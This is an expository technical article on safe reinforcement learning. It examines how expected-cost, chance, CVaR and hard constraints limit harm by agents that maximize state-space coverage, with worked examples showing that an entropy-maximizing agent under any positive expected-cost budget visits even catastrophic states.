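# Expected-cost, chance, CVaR and hard constraints on agents that seek to cover their state space

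## Coverage-seeking agents and safety budgets: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and observing the results. Usually a designer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and the agent learns to maximize the total. A coverage-seeking agent instead learns to visit as many states of its environment as possible, as evenly as possible. Researchers train such agents to explore an environment before anyone has settled on a task. Some states may be harmful, so designers add a safety budget, a limit on the harm the agent may cause. The usual budget limits average harm over many runs, which can stay low even when a few runs go very badly. Stricter budgets limit the probability of harm or the average harm over the worst runs, and the strictest limit harm in every run.

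### States, policies and runs

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect what happens next. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A run (many papers write "episode" or "trajectory") begins in a starting state and follows the policy for T steps, after which the environment resets. The policy and the environment can both be random, so two runs of the same policy can differ.

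A small MDP has four rooms in a row, A, B, C and D. The agent starts in A and can either stay or move to the next room. A run lasts four time steps, so an agent that always moves on spends one step in each room.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of time, averaged over runs, that it spends in each state. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, write it for runs of fixed length as

d_π(s) = (1/T) Σ_t P(s_t = s),

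where s_t is the state at moment t. Other authors let runs go on forever and give later moments geometrically shrinking weights. As Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, explain, that version is the probability of finding the agent in s on stopping the run at a random, geometrically distributed moment. Both versions extend to pairs of a state and an action.

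State entropy is the Shannon entropy of this distribution:

H(d_π) = −Σ_s d_π(s) log d_π(s),

where a state with no visits contributes zero. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The entropy is zero if the agent spends all its time in one state and reaches its maximum, log N for N states, if it divides its time equally.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | State entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
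| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Always move on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 15/32 | 11/32 | 5/32 | 1/32 | 1.62 bits |

In the last row, the coin-tossing policy gives probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of being in A at the four moments, which average to 15/32. The agent can reach D only at the last moment, by moving three times in a row. This has probability 1/8, so the average for D is 1/32. The four terms of the entropy are about 0.51, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.16, which sum to 1.62.

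Because the occupancy measure averages over runs, it doesn't show which visits belonged to the same run. If each run started in a random room and the agent always stayed put, its occupancy would be uniform and its state entropy 2 bits, though no single run would cover more than one room. Yang and Spaan consider only problems with few starting states for a related reason, which is that maximizing state entropy loses its meaning if a run can start anywhere. Covering many states within one run is harder because, as Pratticò and colleagues note, the agent would have to take account of where it has already been.

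### Why train for coverage alone

Maximum state-entropy exploration goes back to *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2019), which studies what an agent can usefully learn in an environment with no reward. The paper proposes finding a policy whose distribution over states is as uniform as possible. Optimizing the policy directly is difficult because state entropy is not a concave function of it. Averaging two policies' action probabilities in each state can produce lower entropy than the average of the two policies' entropies. But the achievable occupancy measures form a convex set on which entropy is concave, so for a fully known MDP, maximizing entropy over these measures is an ordinary convex optimization problem.

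For unknown or large environments, Hazan and colleagues gave an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the occupancy measure so far and builds a temporary reward that is higher in rarely visited states. A standard planner then finds a good policy for that reward, and the algorithm adds this policy to a collection. The final output is a mixture of the collected policies. The agent draws one policy from it at the start of each run and follows that policy to the end.

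Agents are trained to cover their state space because the reward for a later task may be unknown, or so sparse that an agent starting from scratch would hardly ever encounter it. Mutti, Pratissoli and Restelli (2020), in *Task-Agnostic Exploration via Policy Gradient of a Non-Parametric State Entropy Estimate*, compare this coverage phase to an infant's nearly exhaustive exploration of its surroundings, long before it has particular problems to solve. They also cite a more formal argument that if the later task is to reach some unknown goal state, a policy that visits all states uniformly minimizes the worst-case regret, where regret is the shortfall against the best policy for the actual goal. Their algorithm made the objective usable with continuous states, where counting visits is impractical. It estimates entropy from the distance between each visited state and its k-th nearest neighbor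 among the others, so widely scattered visits give a high estimate.

Coverage as an objective differs from the exploration bonuses that many reinforcement learning systems use. A novelty bonus is meant to help the agent find reward, and it fades as states become familiar. Pratticò and colleagues point out that a method may discover many states during training and still end with a policy that keeps to a small region. A coverage-seeking agent is supposed to keep roaming after training, which is useful as a starting point for later tasks. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) recommends coverage for this purpose when pretraining for environments with sparse rewards. However, the objective also continues to favor visiting any hazardous states in the environment.

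### State entropy and policy entropy

The more familiar entropy in reinforcement learning is policy entropy, the randomness of the agent's choice of action in a given state. It can differ widely from state entropy. In the four-room example, the coin-tossing policy has the highest possible policy entropy, 1 bit in every room, but a state entropy of only 1.62 bits. The always-move policy covers the rooms perfectly with a policy entropy of zero.

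Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrated the difference with a simulated manipulation task. They trained agents without obstacles, adding either policy entropy or state entropy to an ordinary reward, and then placed an obstacle on the best path. Policy entropy had mostly added noise around a single dominant path, so blocking that path could make the agent fail completely. The agent with state entropy had learned a wider spread of paths and often got around the obstacle.

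A third quantity, the entropy of state-action pairs, equals state entropy plus the average policy entropy over the states visited. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) maximize it in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*. Ranking policies by state-action entropy instead of state entropy can reverse their order. In the four rooms, the coin-tosser scores 1.62 + 1 = 2.62 bits and the always-mover 2 + 0 = 2 bits, so the coin-tosser now ranks higher even though it hardly ever reaches D. Results about one kind of entropy therefore need checking before anyone applies them to another.

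### Costs, budgets and the constrained MDP

To express harm, a designer adds a cost function c(s, a), a nonnegative number for each state and action. The run cost is the total over one run,

C = Σ_t c(s_t, a_t).

C varies from run to run, so it is a random variable with its own distribution. In one family of simulated locomotion tasks in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. A run lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the budget is 25. Many algorithms discount later costs, which simplifies the mathematics. Yang and Spaan object that physical limits often don't work that way: a kilowatt-hour drawn late in a trip drains an electric vehicle's fixed battery capacity as much as one drawn early.

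A constrained MDP is an MDP with such a cost function and a limit d on the expected run cost. (In this literature, d with a policy as subscript is the occupancy measure, and d on its own is the budget.) Eitan Altman gave the theory its standard form in a 1999 book, which Routledge describes as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, low loss and high throughput. One chapter covers flow and service control in a queue. A limit on expected cost suits a queue of packets, where the average delay is often what an engineer cares about. The fit seems less obvious when the cost stands for a crash, but safe reinforcement learning adopted the formulation too. According to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe learning methods, a limit on expected cumulative cost is now the field's most widely adopted constraint.

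Putting coverage in place of reward gives the problem that Yang and Spaan pose:

maximize H(d_π) subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E[C] is the mean of C over runs. Suppose room D contains a hazard and each moment there costs 1. The always-move policy has C = 1 on every run. The coin-tosser has C = 1 on one run in eight and zero otherwise, a mean of 0.125. A budget of d = 0.5 therefore rules out the policy with the highest state entropy and permits the other, along with many that lie between them.

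One could instead subtract the cost from the objective and dispense with the constraint. The trouble is that somebody must then choose an exchange rate between harm and performance, and a poor choice lets the agent buy one with the other. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give this as a reason for keeping the two apart. For a coverage-seeking agent the exchange rate would be between bits of entropy and units of damage, which is an even stranger thing to have to set in advance. (Algorithms for the constrained problem do often use such a rate internally, but they adjust it until the policy meets the budget.)

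### The kinds of constraint

Expected cost is one choice among several. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations, some of them close variants. The table gives the main ones, together with the constraint on conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of the worst outcomes.

| Constraint | Formula | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
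| Expected-cost | E[C] ≤ d | The mean of C over runs is at most d. |
| Chance | P(C > b) ≤ δ | The probability that C exceeds a threshold b is at most δ. |
| CVaR | CVaR_α(C) ≤ d | The average of C over the worst fraction α of runs is at most d. |
| Almost-sure | P(C ≤ Δ) = 1 | C stays within a budget Δ on every run, except on a set of probability zero. |
| State-wise hard | (s_t, a_t) ∈ K for every t | At every step the state and action lie in a permitted set K. |

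A common variant of the chance constraint limits the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. This is the same formula with a cost of 1 for each unsafe state and b = 0.

CVaR needs a more exact definition because runs at the boundary of the worst fraction can have equal costs. Let q(u) be the u-quantile of C, the smallest cost that a fraction u of runs does not exceed. Tetteh and Fleming define CVaR_α(C) as the average of q(u) for u between 1 − α and 1, which is (1/α) times the integral of q over that interval. With α = 0.1 and 100 recorded runs, they average the ten highest costs to estimate it. Some authors label the same quantity by 1 − α, so a "CVaR at 0.9" in one paper can be a "CVaR at 0.1" in another.

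### Catastrophic and irreversible states

A cost function records how bad a state is, which is separate from whether the agent can get out of it. A catastrophic state is one whose harm is very large, even if it lasts only a moment. An irreversible state is one from which the agent cannot return to the states it could reach before. A helicopter crash is both catastrophic and irreversible, but a state can be one without the other. Yang and Spaan mention an agent that causes a blackout by exploring freely while it runs a power network, which is catastrophic, although operators can usually restore the supply. If a door locks behind a robot in an empty storeroom, the robot's state is irreversible but harms nobody.

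Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, tied irreversibility to the assumption of ergodicity. An MDP is ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other by following some policy or, as they put it informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." Most exploration algorithms of the time relied on this assumption, but most physical systems violate it. They instead allowed only policies that preserve, with a chosen probability, the agent's ability to return home.

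Work on coverage kept this assumption. Mutti and colleagues require every policy to produce an ergodic process, and they acknowledge that this excludes "unsafe behaviors or dangerous states." This requirement is a reasonable way to isolate the exploration problem, but it removes the cases where one would want a safety budget.

State entropy by itself does not measure irreversibility. Suppose the door of room D locks behind the agent. The always-move policy still reaches D at the end of the run, and its state entropy is still 2 bits. In a simulator, the reset then puts the agent back in A without anyone's help, but in the real world somebody has to open the door. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore models recovery from irreversible states as a request for human help.

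### Safety of the final policy and safety during learning

A constraint also has to specify which policy it applies to. An agent passes through many policies while it learns, and the constrained problem above restricts only the solution. That may be enough if training takes place in a simulator, but when a real robot does the learning, every intermediate policy acts on real objects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. The method of Yang and Spaan increases its penalty on cost when sampled runs exceed the budget on average, so it reacts only after the excess cost has occurred.

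The stricter requirement, which Wendl and colleagues use, is that E[C] ≤ d for the policy of every training episode n = 1, …, N. They start from a conservative policy that already meets the budget, and their algorithm switches back to it whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost would reach d. Such caution can slow learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a safe final policy and few violations in training as separate goals, and notes that an action may look dangerous only because the agent has tried it too few times to judge its risk.

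The policies a constraint covers are independent of the feature of C it limits. Wendl and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds throughout training with high probability, but it limits expected cost, so a single training run can exceed d without violating it.

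## What a limit on expected cost leaves open

How far a single run can exceed the budget, and how often, has an exact answer. Take any threshold x above d, and replace C by a cruder quantity that equals x when C is at least x and zero otherwise. Costs are never negative, so the cruder quantity never exceeds C, and its mean, x · P(C ≥ x), cannot exceed the mean of C. A policy with E[C] ≤ d therefore satisfies

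P(C ≥ x) ≤ d/x,

which is Markov's inequality. With a budget of 25 and runs of 1,000 steps, as in the locomotion tasks described earlier, at most a quarter of runs can cost 100 or more. At most one run in forty can cost 1,000, which means breaking the speed limit at every step.

Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about the policy, because a simple policy attains it. At the start of each run, the agent has probability d/x of choosing a plan that costs exactly x, and otherwise chooses one that costs nothing (assuming the environment offers both). The mean cost is (d/x) · x = d, which meets the limit. So a robot that speeds for a whole run with probability 1/40, and otherwise obeys the speed limit, is within its budget. Over 100 runs, the probability that it speeds in at least one is about 92%.

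Constrained optimization can produce something like this policy, even though it looks contrived. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni et al., 2020) shows that a constrained MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, since mixing a plan below the cost limit with one above it can meet the limit exactly. For discounted problems, Feinberg and Shwartz found optimal policies that need little randomization over any run, with the amount limited by the number of constraints (*Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, 1996). With one constraint, a single random choice at the right point can be enough. How close trained agents come to the bound is an empirical question.

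Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call expected-cost constraints "soft" for this reason. They note one exception, a budget of zero. If costs are never negative and their mean is zero, then C is zero with probability one. Under any positive budget, rare runs can still cost far more than the budget.

### Averaging over starting situations

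In Wachi and colleagues' formulation, E[C] averages over the distribution of starting states as well as over chance within each run. If one starting state has probability w and all the others cost nothing, the limit d allows an expected cost of up to d/w from that state.

Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, work through a small case. A planner faces one of two equally likely situations, A and B, and wants to break a safety limit at most 5% of the time. The choice is between three plans:

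| Plan | Reward | Violations in A | Violations in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the 5% applies to the average, the best choice is the cautious plan in both situations. It earns 0.8 and violates the limit in exactly 5% of cases, but every violation falls in B, where the rate is 10%. If the 5% applies to the plan chosen in each situation, the planner must defer in B, and the mean reward drops to 0.55. (A rule that limits the rate within each situation, but allows randomization, permits an even mixture of caution and deferral in B. That earns 0.675 overall.)

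The paper then tests reward-seeking agents on five air-strike scenarios in a wargame simulator, with 200 fresh test missions per scenario. Two of the policies trained to a 5% average had overall violation rates of 3.4% and 3.9%, so both met the constraint as written. But all their violations were in a single scenario, at rates of 17.0% and 19.5%. With five equally weighted scenarios, a 5% average allows a rate of up to 25% in one scenario if the other four have no violations. This was not the usual outcome, and the same training methods, started from another random seed, kept every scenario within 5%. However, the average does not show when violations are concentrated in one scenario.

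Setting a separate limit on expected cost for each scenario fixes this if someone can list the scenarios and test each one. Each limit still constrains only the average cost within its scenario, so Markov's inequality applies again.

### Averaging over time

The run cost also adds up harm over time, which matters most for states the agent cannot leave. Suppose a state is absorbing, so an agent that enters it stays until the run ends, and each step there costs 1. The table gives the total cost for a run of 1,000 steps, numbered 0 to 999, first as a plain sum and then with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies the cost at step t by 0.99^t.

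| Step of entry | Plain cost | Discounted cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.65 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.0075 |
| 975 | 25 | 0.0012 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.00004 |

Under an undiscounted budget of 25, the agent may enter the absorbing state on every run if it waits until step 975. Discounting shortens the wait. A cost at step 500 has a weight of only about 0.0066, and under a discounted budget of 1 the agent may enter at step 460 every time. But if the state represents a burnt-out motor, entering it at step 975 ruins the motor as much as entering it at step 0.

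The problem carries over to coverage-seeking agents. Wolf and colleagues, who maximize state-action entropy, give a limit on discounted cumulative cost as one example of the constraints their method handles. They discount entropy in the same way, so a late visit to a hazard adds little to either coverage or cost. Because late behavior has so little effect on the objective or the constraint, the agent has little incentive to be careful late in the run.

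One alternative is to let the run go on forever and limit the long-run average cost per step. An agent that ends in the absorbing state then has a long-run average of 1 no matter when it entered, so entering late no longer lowers its cost. But any finite number of passing harms adds nothing to the long-run average. A thousand crashes that cost 1 each add 1,000/T to the average over T steps, which tends to zero as T grows. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) uses this property in a proof, dropping all costs before a chosen time because they vanish in the limit. The constraint also still averages over runs, so a limit of 0.05 allows one run in twenty to end in the absorbing state.

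In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) ruled out those permanently bad runs by accepting a policy only if its time-average cost stays below the limit with probability one. They found this equivalent to the expected-average constraint for certain classes of MDPs, but in many nontrivial problems the two constraints permit different policies and have different optimal ones. Their main results cover communicating MDPs, which are ergodic in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense and so have no irreversible states. Two years later, they removed this restriction in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*. They split the state space into recurrent classes, groups of states where the process can circulate forever, and analyzed each separately. They showed that if any policy meets the constraint, then policies that choose actions from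 the current state alone can come arbitrarily close to the best.

A sample-path constraint of this kind applies to each run separately but still averages cost over time. It therefore forbids a 5% chance of staying in the costly region forever, but permits a crash that is certain to happen on the first day.

### Haviv's objection

Haviv argued for sample-path constraints on different grounds in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). He objected that the best policy under an expected constraint can look wrong partway through a run.

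Chong and colleagues reproduce his example. With probability 1/2, the process moves by chance alone into a region where the agent earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise the agent reaches a state y, where it must choose between two actions. Action a leads to a region where it earns $10 a step, and action b to one where it earns $20 a step and spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected frequency of bad states is 12.5%.

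Choosing b breaks the limit, because 0.5 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15, so the only permitted policy is to choose a. Yet an agent that started in y under the same limit would choose b, since 10% is less than 12.5%. An agent that reaches y later must choose a, giving up half its income because of a misfortune that can no longer happen to it. This conflicts with Bellman's principle, which holds that an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it can reach. Most methods for solving MDPs rely on this principle.

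This example is a weak objection about safety because the agent errs on the side of caution. Chong and colleagues add a case in which the agent is not cautious enough. Someone has a small probability ε of winning a lottery and wants to be broke at most 30% of the time in expectation. If they would be broke only 20% of the time after losing, the unused 10 percentage points, multiplied by (1 − ε)/ε, are added to the limit after winning. With ε = 0.01, that limit becomes 0.3 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.2. A frequency cannot exceed 1, so the constraint has no effect after a win, and the optimal policy is to squander the winnings.

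This is like the coin-tossing policy from Markov's inequality, except that the randomness comes from the environment rather than the policy. If a branch is rare enough, the limit allows the agent to do anything on it, including costly things that a coverage objective can reward.

Chong and colleagues defend a modified form of Bellman's principle. They show that the policy is still optimal at y if one adjusts the limit for what happens on the other branches. In Haviv's example, the unlucky branch exceeds the limit by 7.5 points and is as likely as y, so the adjusted limit at y is 5%, and a is the right choice. They suspect that this would not satisfy Haviv, because the limit still depends on events that the agent knows did not happen.

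A sample-path constraint forbids the squandering, but no policy satisfies it in Haviv's example, since half of all runs enter the 20% region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues therefore propose to constrain only the consequences of decisions, with a separate limit on each region that a choice can lead to. Action b then becomes acceptable at y, and entering the unlucky branch by chance does not count against the policy. This seems right where a designer knows the branches in advance, but it is harder to apply to an agent whose task is to discover them.

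### Averaging over successive policies

Many theoretical guarantees also average over the successive policies of training. Let E_n[C] be the expected run cost of the n-th training policy. A common guarantee limits the growth of

Σ_n (E_n[C] − d),

where a policy below the budget contributes a negative term. Suppose training alternates between policies with expected costs of 50 and 0, under a budget of 25. The terms are +25 and −25, and they cancel after every pair, although every second policy is at twice its budget. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* uses the term "error cancellations" for this.

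In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) add up only the amounts by which expected cost exceeds the limit, Σ_n max(0, E_n[C] − d). In the alternating example, this sum grows by 25 with every pair. They call this measure strong regret, and they call it weak regret when expected costs below the limit can cancel those above it. They illustrate the difference with a vehicle that crashes into a wall in one episode and drives overly safely in the next.

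Common training methods tend to produce this alternation because they keep adjusting a penalty on cost as the policy goes over or under budget. The policy and the penalty can then swing around the solution indefinitely, so the average over training converges while the individual policies do not. Müller and colleagues damp the swings by adding a bonus for policy entropy and a quadratic term in the penalty. They prove that the strong sum then grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. In their simulations of simple environments, only the damped algorithm achieved this.

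*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) improves on this with a safety margin that shrinks during training, which keeps the strong sum nearly constant. The paper calls weak regret inadequate for safety-critical tasks. It also observes that a safety margin alone is not enough, since earlier methods used one to offset the accumulated violation and still oscillated.

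Constrained coverage has had the same weakness. Wolf and colleagues identify only one earlier policy-gradient method for the problem that works with general policies and without a model of the environment, and its guarantees held for averages over training. Such guarantees, they write, "permit cancellations in constraint violations." One cannot simply deploy the average either, because averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not generally give a sensible policy. Wolf and colleagues' own guarantee applies to the last policy, whose expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than a chosen tolerance.

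Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, require that, with high probability, every policy used in training meets the budget. Their algorithm needs a policy that is known to be strictly safe. It runs this policy until the estimate of its cost is precise enough, then optimizes against pessimistic cost estimates. In the simple one-step problem they analyze first, the number of episodes spent on the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the length of training. Despite the name "episode-wise safety," this guarantee limits only expected cost, as does that of Wendl and colleagues.

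### The case for expected cost

Expected cost remains popular largely because its mathematics is so convenient. For runs of T steps,

E[C] = T Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) c(s,a),

which is a weighted sum of the occupancies d_π(s,a). In the four-room example, the coin-tosser spends 1/32 of its time in the hazardous room D, and 4 × 1/32 gives the expected cost of 0.125 found earlier.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set out what follows for an ordinary reward in a finite, known, discounted MDP. The unknowns are the occupancies x(s,a), which cannot be negative. One set of equations balances the flow into and out of each state:

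Σ_a x(s,a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s',a'} P(s | s',a') x(s',a').

Here γ is the discount factor, ρ(s) the probability of starting in s, and P the transition probability. The budget adds a linear inequality. Since the total reward is also linear in x, maximizing it under the budget is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably at moderate sizes. Maximizing state entropy also remains a convex problem, because a linear constraint leaves the set of achievable occupancies convex. The solution also provides a Lagrange multiplier for the budget, which measures how much the objective falls when the budget is tightened slightly.

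Because the objective and the constraint depend only on occupancy, they cannot distinguish between policies that distribute the same expected cost differently across runs. Suppose an agent can choose at each of 100 steps whether to stand in a safe room or a hazardous one. If it picks the hazardous room with probability 1% at every step, its expected number of hazardous steps is 1, and fewer than one run in ten million has 10 or more. If it instead chooses one room at the start for the whole run, and picks the hazardous one with probability 1%, the expected number is still 1, but one run in a hundred has 100 hazardous steps. The two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same state entropy, about 0.08 bits.

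A good choice of cost function answers much of this. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 on first entering a catastrophic state and no cost at any other time. C is then either 0 or 1, so

E[C] = 0 · P(C = 0) + 1 · P(C = 1) = P(catastrophe).

A budget of 0.001 now limits the probability of a catastrophe to one in a thousand per run, and the problem is still a linear program. Bagci and colleagues define their cost this way, which is why their budgets are violation rates. Maeda, Watahiki and colleagues (2019), in *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP*, use the same definition for accidents so serious that one would ruin a project. They compute the risk of an action recursively, as the probability of an accident at this step plus the probability of no accident at this step times the remaining risk.

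If the catastrophic state is absorbing, the agent enters it at most once. If the agent can leave and return, the state representation must record whether the first entry has happened, or the cost will count repeat visits. A cost that counts every step in an unsafe state still limits the probability of entry, because the probability of any visit is at most the expected number of visits, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to link the two constraints. But this limit can be far stricter than intended. If each entry leads to 100 unsafe steps, a limit of 0.01 expected unsafe steps allows entry on only one run in ten thousand.

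Discounting makes the expected cost lower than the probability of catastrophe. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering the catastrophic state at step 500 incurs a cost of 0.0066 instead of 1, so a budget of 0.0066 permits a catastrophe at that step on every run. The expected cost also stops matching the probability if ordinary costs share the budget. A designer can roughly compensate by giving the catastrophe a very large cost M, since Markov's inequality then limits its probability to d/M, where d is the budget. With d = 25 and M = 1,000,000, the limit is one run in 40,000.

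Small probabilities also take many trials to verify. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan's violation rate is at most 5%. For a rate of one in a thousand, the same calculation gives about 3,000 trials, and each trial outside a simulator risks the catastrophe.

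## Why an entropy-maximizing agent uses up its budget

A limit on expected cost permits rare, very costly runs, but whether an agent gains anything from them depends on its objective. An agent that maximizes ordinary reward gains from entering a hazardous room only if there is reward in the room or beyond it. An agent that maximizes state entropy gains from entering any room it has never visited, and the first few visits add the most. Under any positive budget on expected cost, the exact optimum therefore includes every state the agent can reach, even catastrophic ones. This result is derived from the definitions rather than from experiments, and real agents can depart from it in several ways.

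### The argument

Take a finite MDP in which some policy has zero cost, and a budget d > 0. Let π* have the highest state entropy of all policies with E[C] ≤ d. Suppose, for contradiction, that π* never visits some state z that another policy can reach.

If an agent picks one of several policies at random at the start of each run, its occupancy measure and expected cost are averages of those policies' values. The set of achievable occupancy measures is therefore convex. In a finite MDP it is also a closed and bounded polytope, and Wolf and colleagues note that this guarantees a best policy exists.

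A state with occupancy q contributes q log(1/q) to the entropy. Per unit of time spent there, that is log(1/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero. Suppose the agent follows π* on a fraction 1 − ε of runs and, on the rest, a policy that spends a share p of its time in z. State z now contributes at least εp log(1/(εp)) for small ε. The other states together lose at most εH(d_π*), because their entropy terms are concave and never negative. The net gain is at least

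ε [p log(1/(εp)) − H(d_π*)].

The first term in the brackets grows as ε shrinks, and the second is fixed, so the gain is positive once ε is small enough. In the four-room example, if π* divides its time evenly among A, B and C, its entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Mixing in the always-move policy, for which p = 1/4, then guarantees a gain for any ε below 4/81, or about 5%.

If π* already costs d, the extra visits would break the limit, and this is where the zero-cost policy comes in. Let K be the expected run cost of the policy that reaches z, and assume that K is greater than d. When the agent gives a fraction ε of its runs to that policy, it gives a further (K/d − 1)ε to the zero-cost policy. The expected cost of the whole mixture is then at most

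(1 − (K/d)ε)d + εK = d.

Even if the zero-cost runs cover very little, the total loss of entropy is at most (K/d)εH(d_π*). This bound is proportional to ε, so for small enough ε the gain from z is larger. The mixture then has higher entropy than π* within the same budget, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal.

The argument holds even if state z is catastrophic or irreversible, as long as its cost is finite. The budget enters the argument only through K/d, which is finite for any positive d. At d = 0 the argument fails, because no number of zero-cost runs can offset one with a positive cost. The agent then avoids every state with a positive cost, as well as any harmless state it can reach only through a costly one. For state-action entropy, the same reasoning applies to state-action pairs, so the exact optimum gives positive probability to every action in every reachable state.

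If every policy with the highest possible entropy costs more than the budget d, then the best policy within the budget costs exactly d. If it cost less, the agent could mix in a little of one of those policies, which would raise the entropy without exceeding the budget.

### How much time goes to hazards

A positive probability can still be negligible, so the amounts matter. They are easiest to calculate without dynamics, when the agent can move freely between states and any distribution p(s) is achievable. Let c(s) be the cost of one step in s, and let b = d/T be the budget per step. The agent maximizes −Σ p(s) log p(s) subject to Σ p(s) = 1 and Σ p(s)c(s) ≤ b. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for the budget, the quantity −log p(s) − 1 − λc(s) must be the same for every state, which gives

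p(s) ∝ exp(−λc(s)).

This is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, with cost in place of energy. The multiplier λ is the entropy the agent would gain per unit of extra budget. Raising a state's cost makes visits to it exponentially rarer, but no finite cost brings them to zero.

Suppose there are 90 safe states, which cost nothing, and 10 hazardous states, which cost 1 per step. If the agent spends a share h of its time in hazards and divides its time evenly within each group, its entropy is

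H(h) = (1 − h) log(90/(1 − h)) + h log(10/h),

and the value of extra budget is the slope, λ = log((1 − h)/(9h)). The table uses natural logarithms, for which the unit is the nat.

| Time allowed in hazards | Entropy (nats) | Value of extra budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.4998 | unlimited |
| 0.01% | 4.5006 | 7.01 |
| 0.1% | 4.5055 | 4.71 |
| 1% | 4.5338 | 2.40 |
| 5% | 4.5885 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 4.6052 | 0 |

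With a budget of 1%, the agent uses all of it. Its entropy is about 4.534 nats, compared with 4.500 if it stayed out of the hazards, and extra budget would raise entropy at a rate of ln 11 nats per unit of budget. The tighter the budget, the more the agent would gain from loosening it. Extra budget stops increasing entropy only at 10%, where coverage is perfectly even.

The exponential form also suggests a defense, which is to assign a higher cost to a catastrophe than to minor hazards. Suppose nine of the hazards still cost 1, but the tenth is a catastrophe that costs 10, with the same budget of 0.01 per step. The multiplier is about 2.29, and the agent spends almost all of its budget on the minor hazards and roughly one step in 800 billion in the catastrophic state. If the designer had given the catastrophe the same cost as the others, the agent would spend a tenth of its hazardous time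 there, or one step in a thousand.

So graded costs can make a coverage-seeking agent very safe even under a limit on expected cost. But this works only if the designer knows in advance which hazards are the worst, and if there are minor hazards to use up the budget. If the catastrophic state is the only hazard, the agent uses the whole budget on it and again visits it on 0.01/10 of its steps, or one in a thousand. Dynamics can make matters worse, since safe states that lie beyond the catastrophic one give the agent another reason to pass through it.

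### Approximate optima and finite samples

An agent near the optimum need not enter the hazards. In the 90/10 example, staying out lowers the entropy by only 0.034 nats, less than 1% of the total. A training method that stops within 0.034 nats of the optimum might therefore stop at a policy that never enters the hazards. With a budget of 0.01%, the difference is 0.0008 nats, which noise in training could easily hide.

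Some algorithms also optimize a substitute for the entropy. Wolf and colleagues analyze a smoothed version, −Σ p log(p + σ), in which the first visits to a state are worth log(1/σ) per unit of time instead of an unlimited amount. They set σ to the target accuracy divided by four times the number of state-action pairs, so with 100 pairs and an accuracy of 0.01, the first visits are worth about 10.6 nats. In the 90/10 example, the agent still uses its whole budget because extra visits have a positive value, but it can now leave out a high-cost state altogether. Time in the catastrophic state, which has a cost of 10, would use up budget worth 10λ, or about 23 nats. That is more than the 10.6 nats the first visits are worth, so the best share of time for that state is zero.

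In continuous environments, the nearest-neighbor estimate of Mutti and colleagues is unbiased only in the limit of many samples. Each of the N states in a batch contributes 1/N times the logarithm of the volume around it, plus a constant, so a hazard that is absent from the batch contributes nothing. Their algorithm evaluates a changed policy by reweighting the states already in the batch, so the evaluation leaves out any new states the policy would reach. At first, the agent therefore finds hazards only because its actions are partly random. A visit that lands far from all the others raises the estimate, and the next training steps can make such visits more likely. Distance depends on how the designer scales the state variables, so the incentive to visit a region depends on its size in those coordinates, not its importance.

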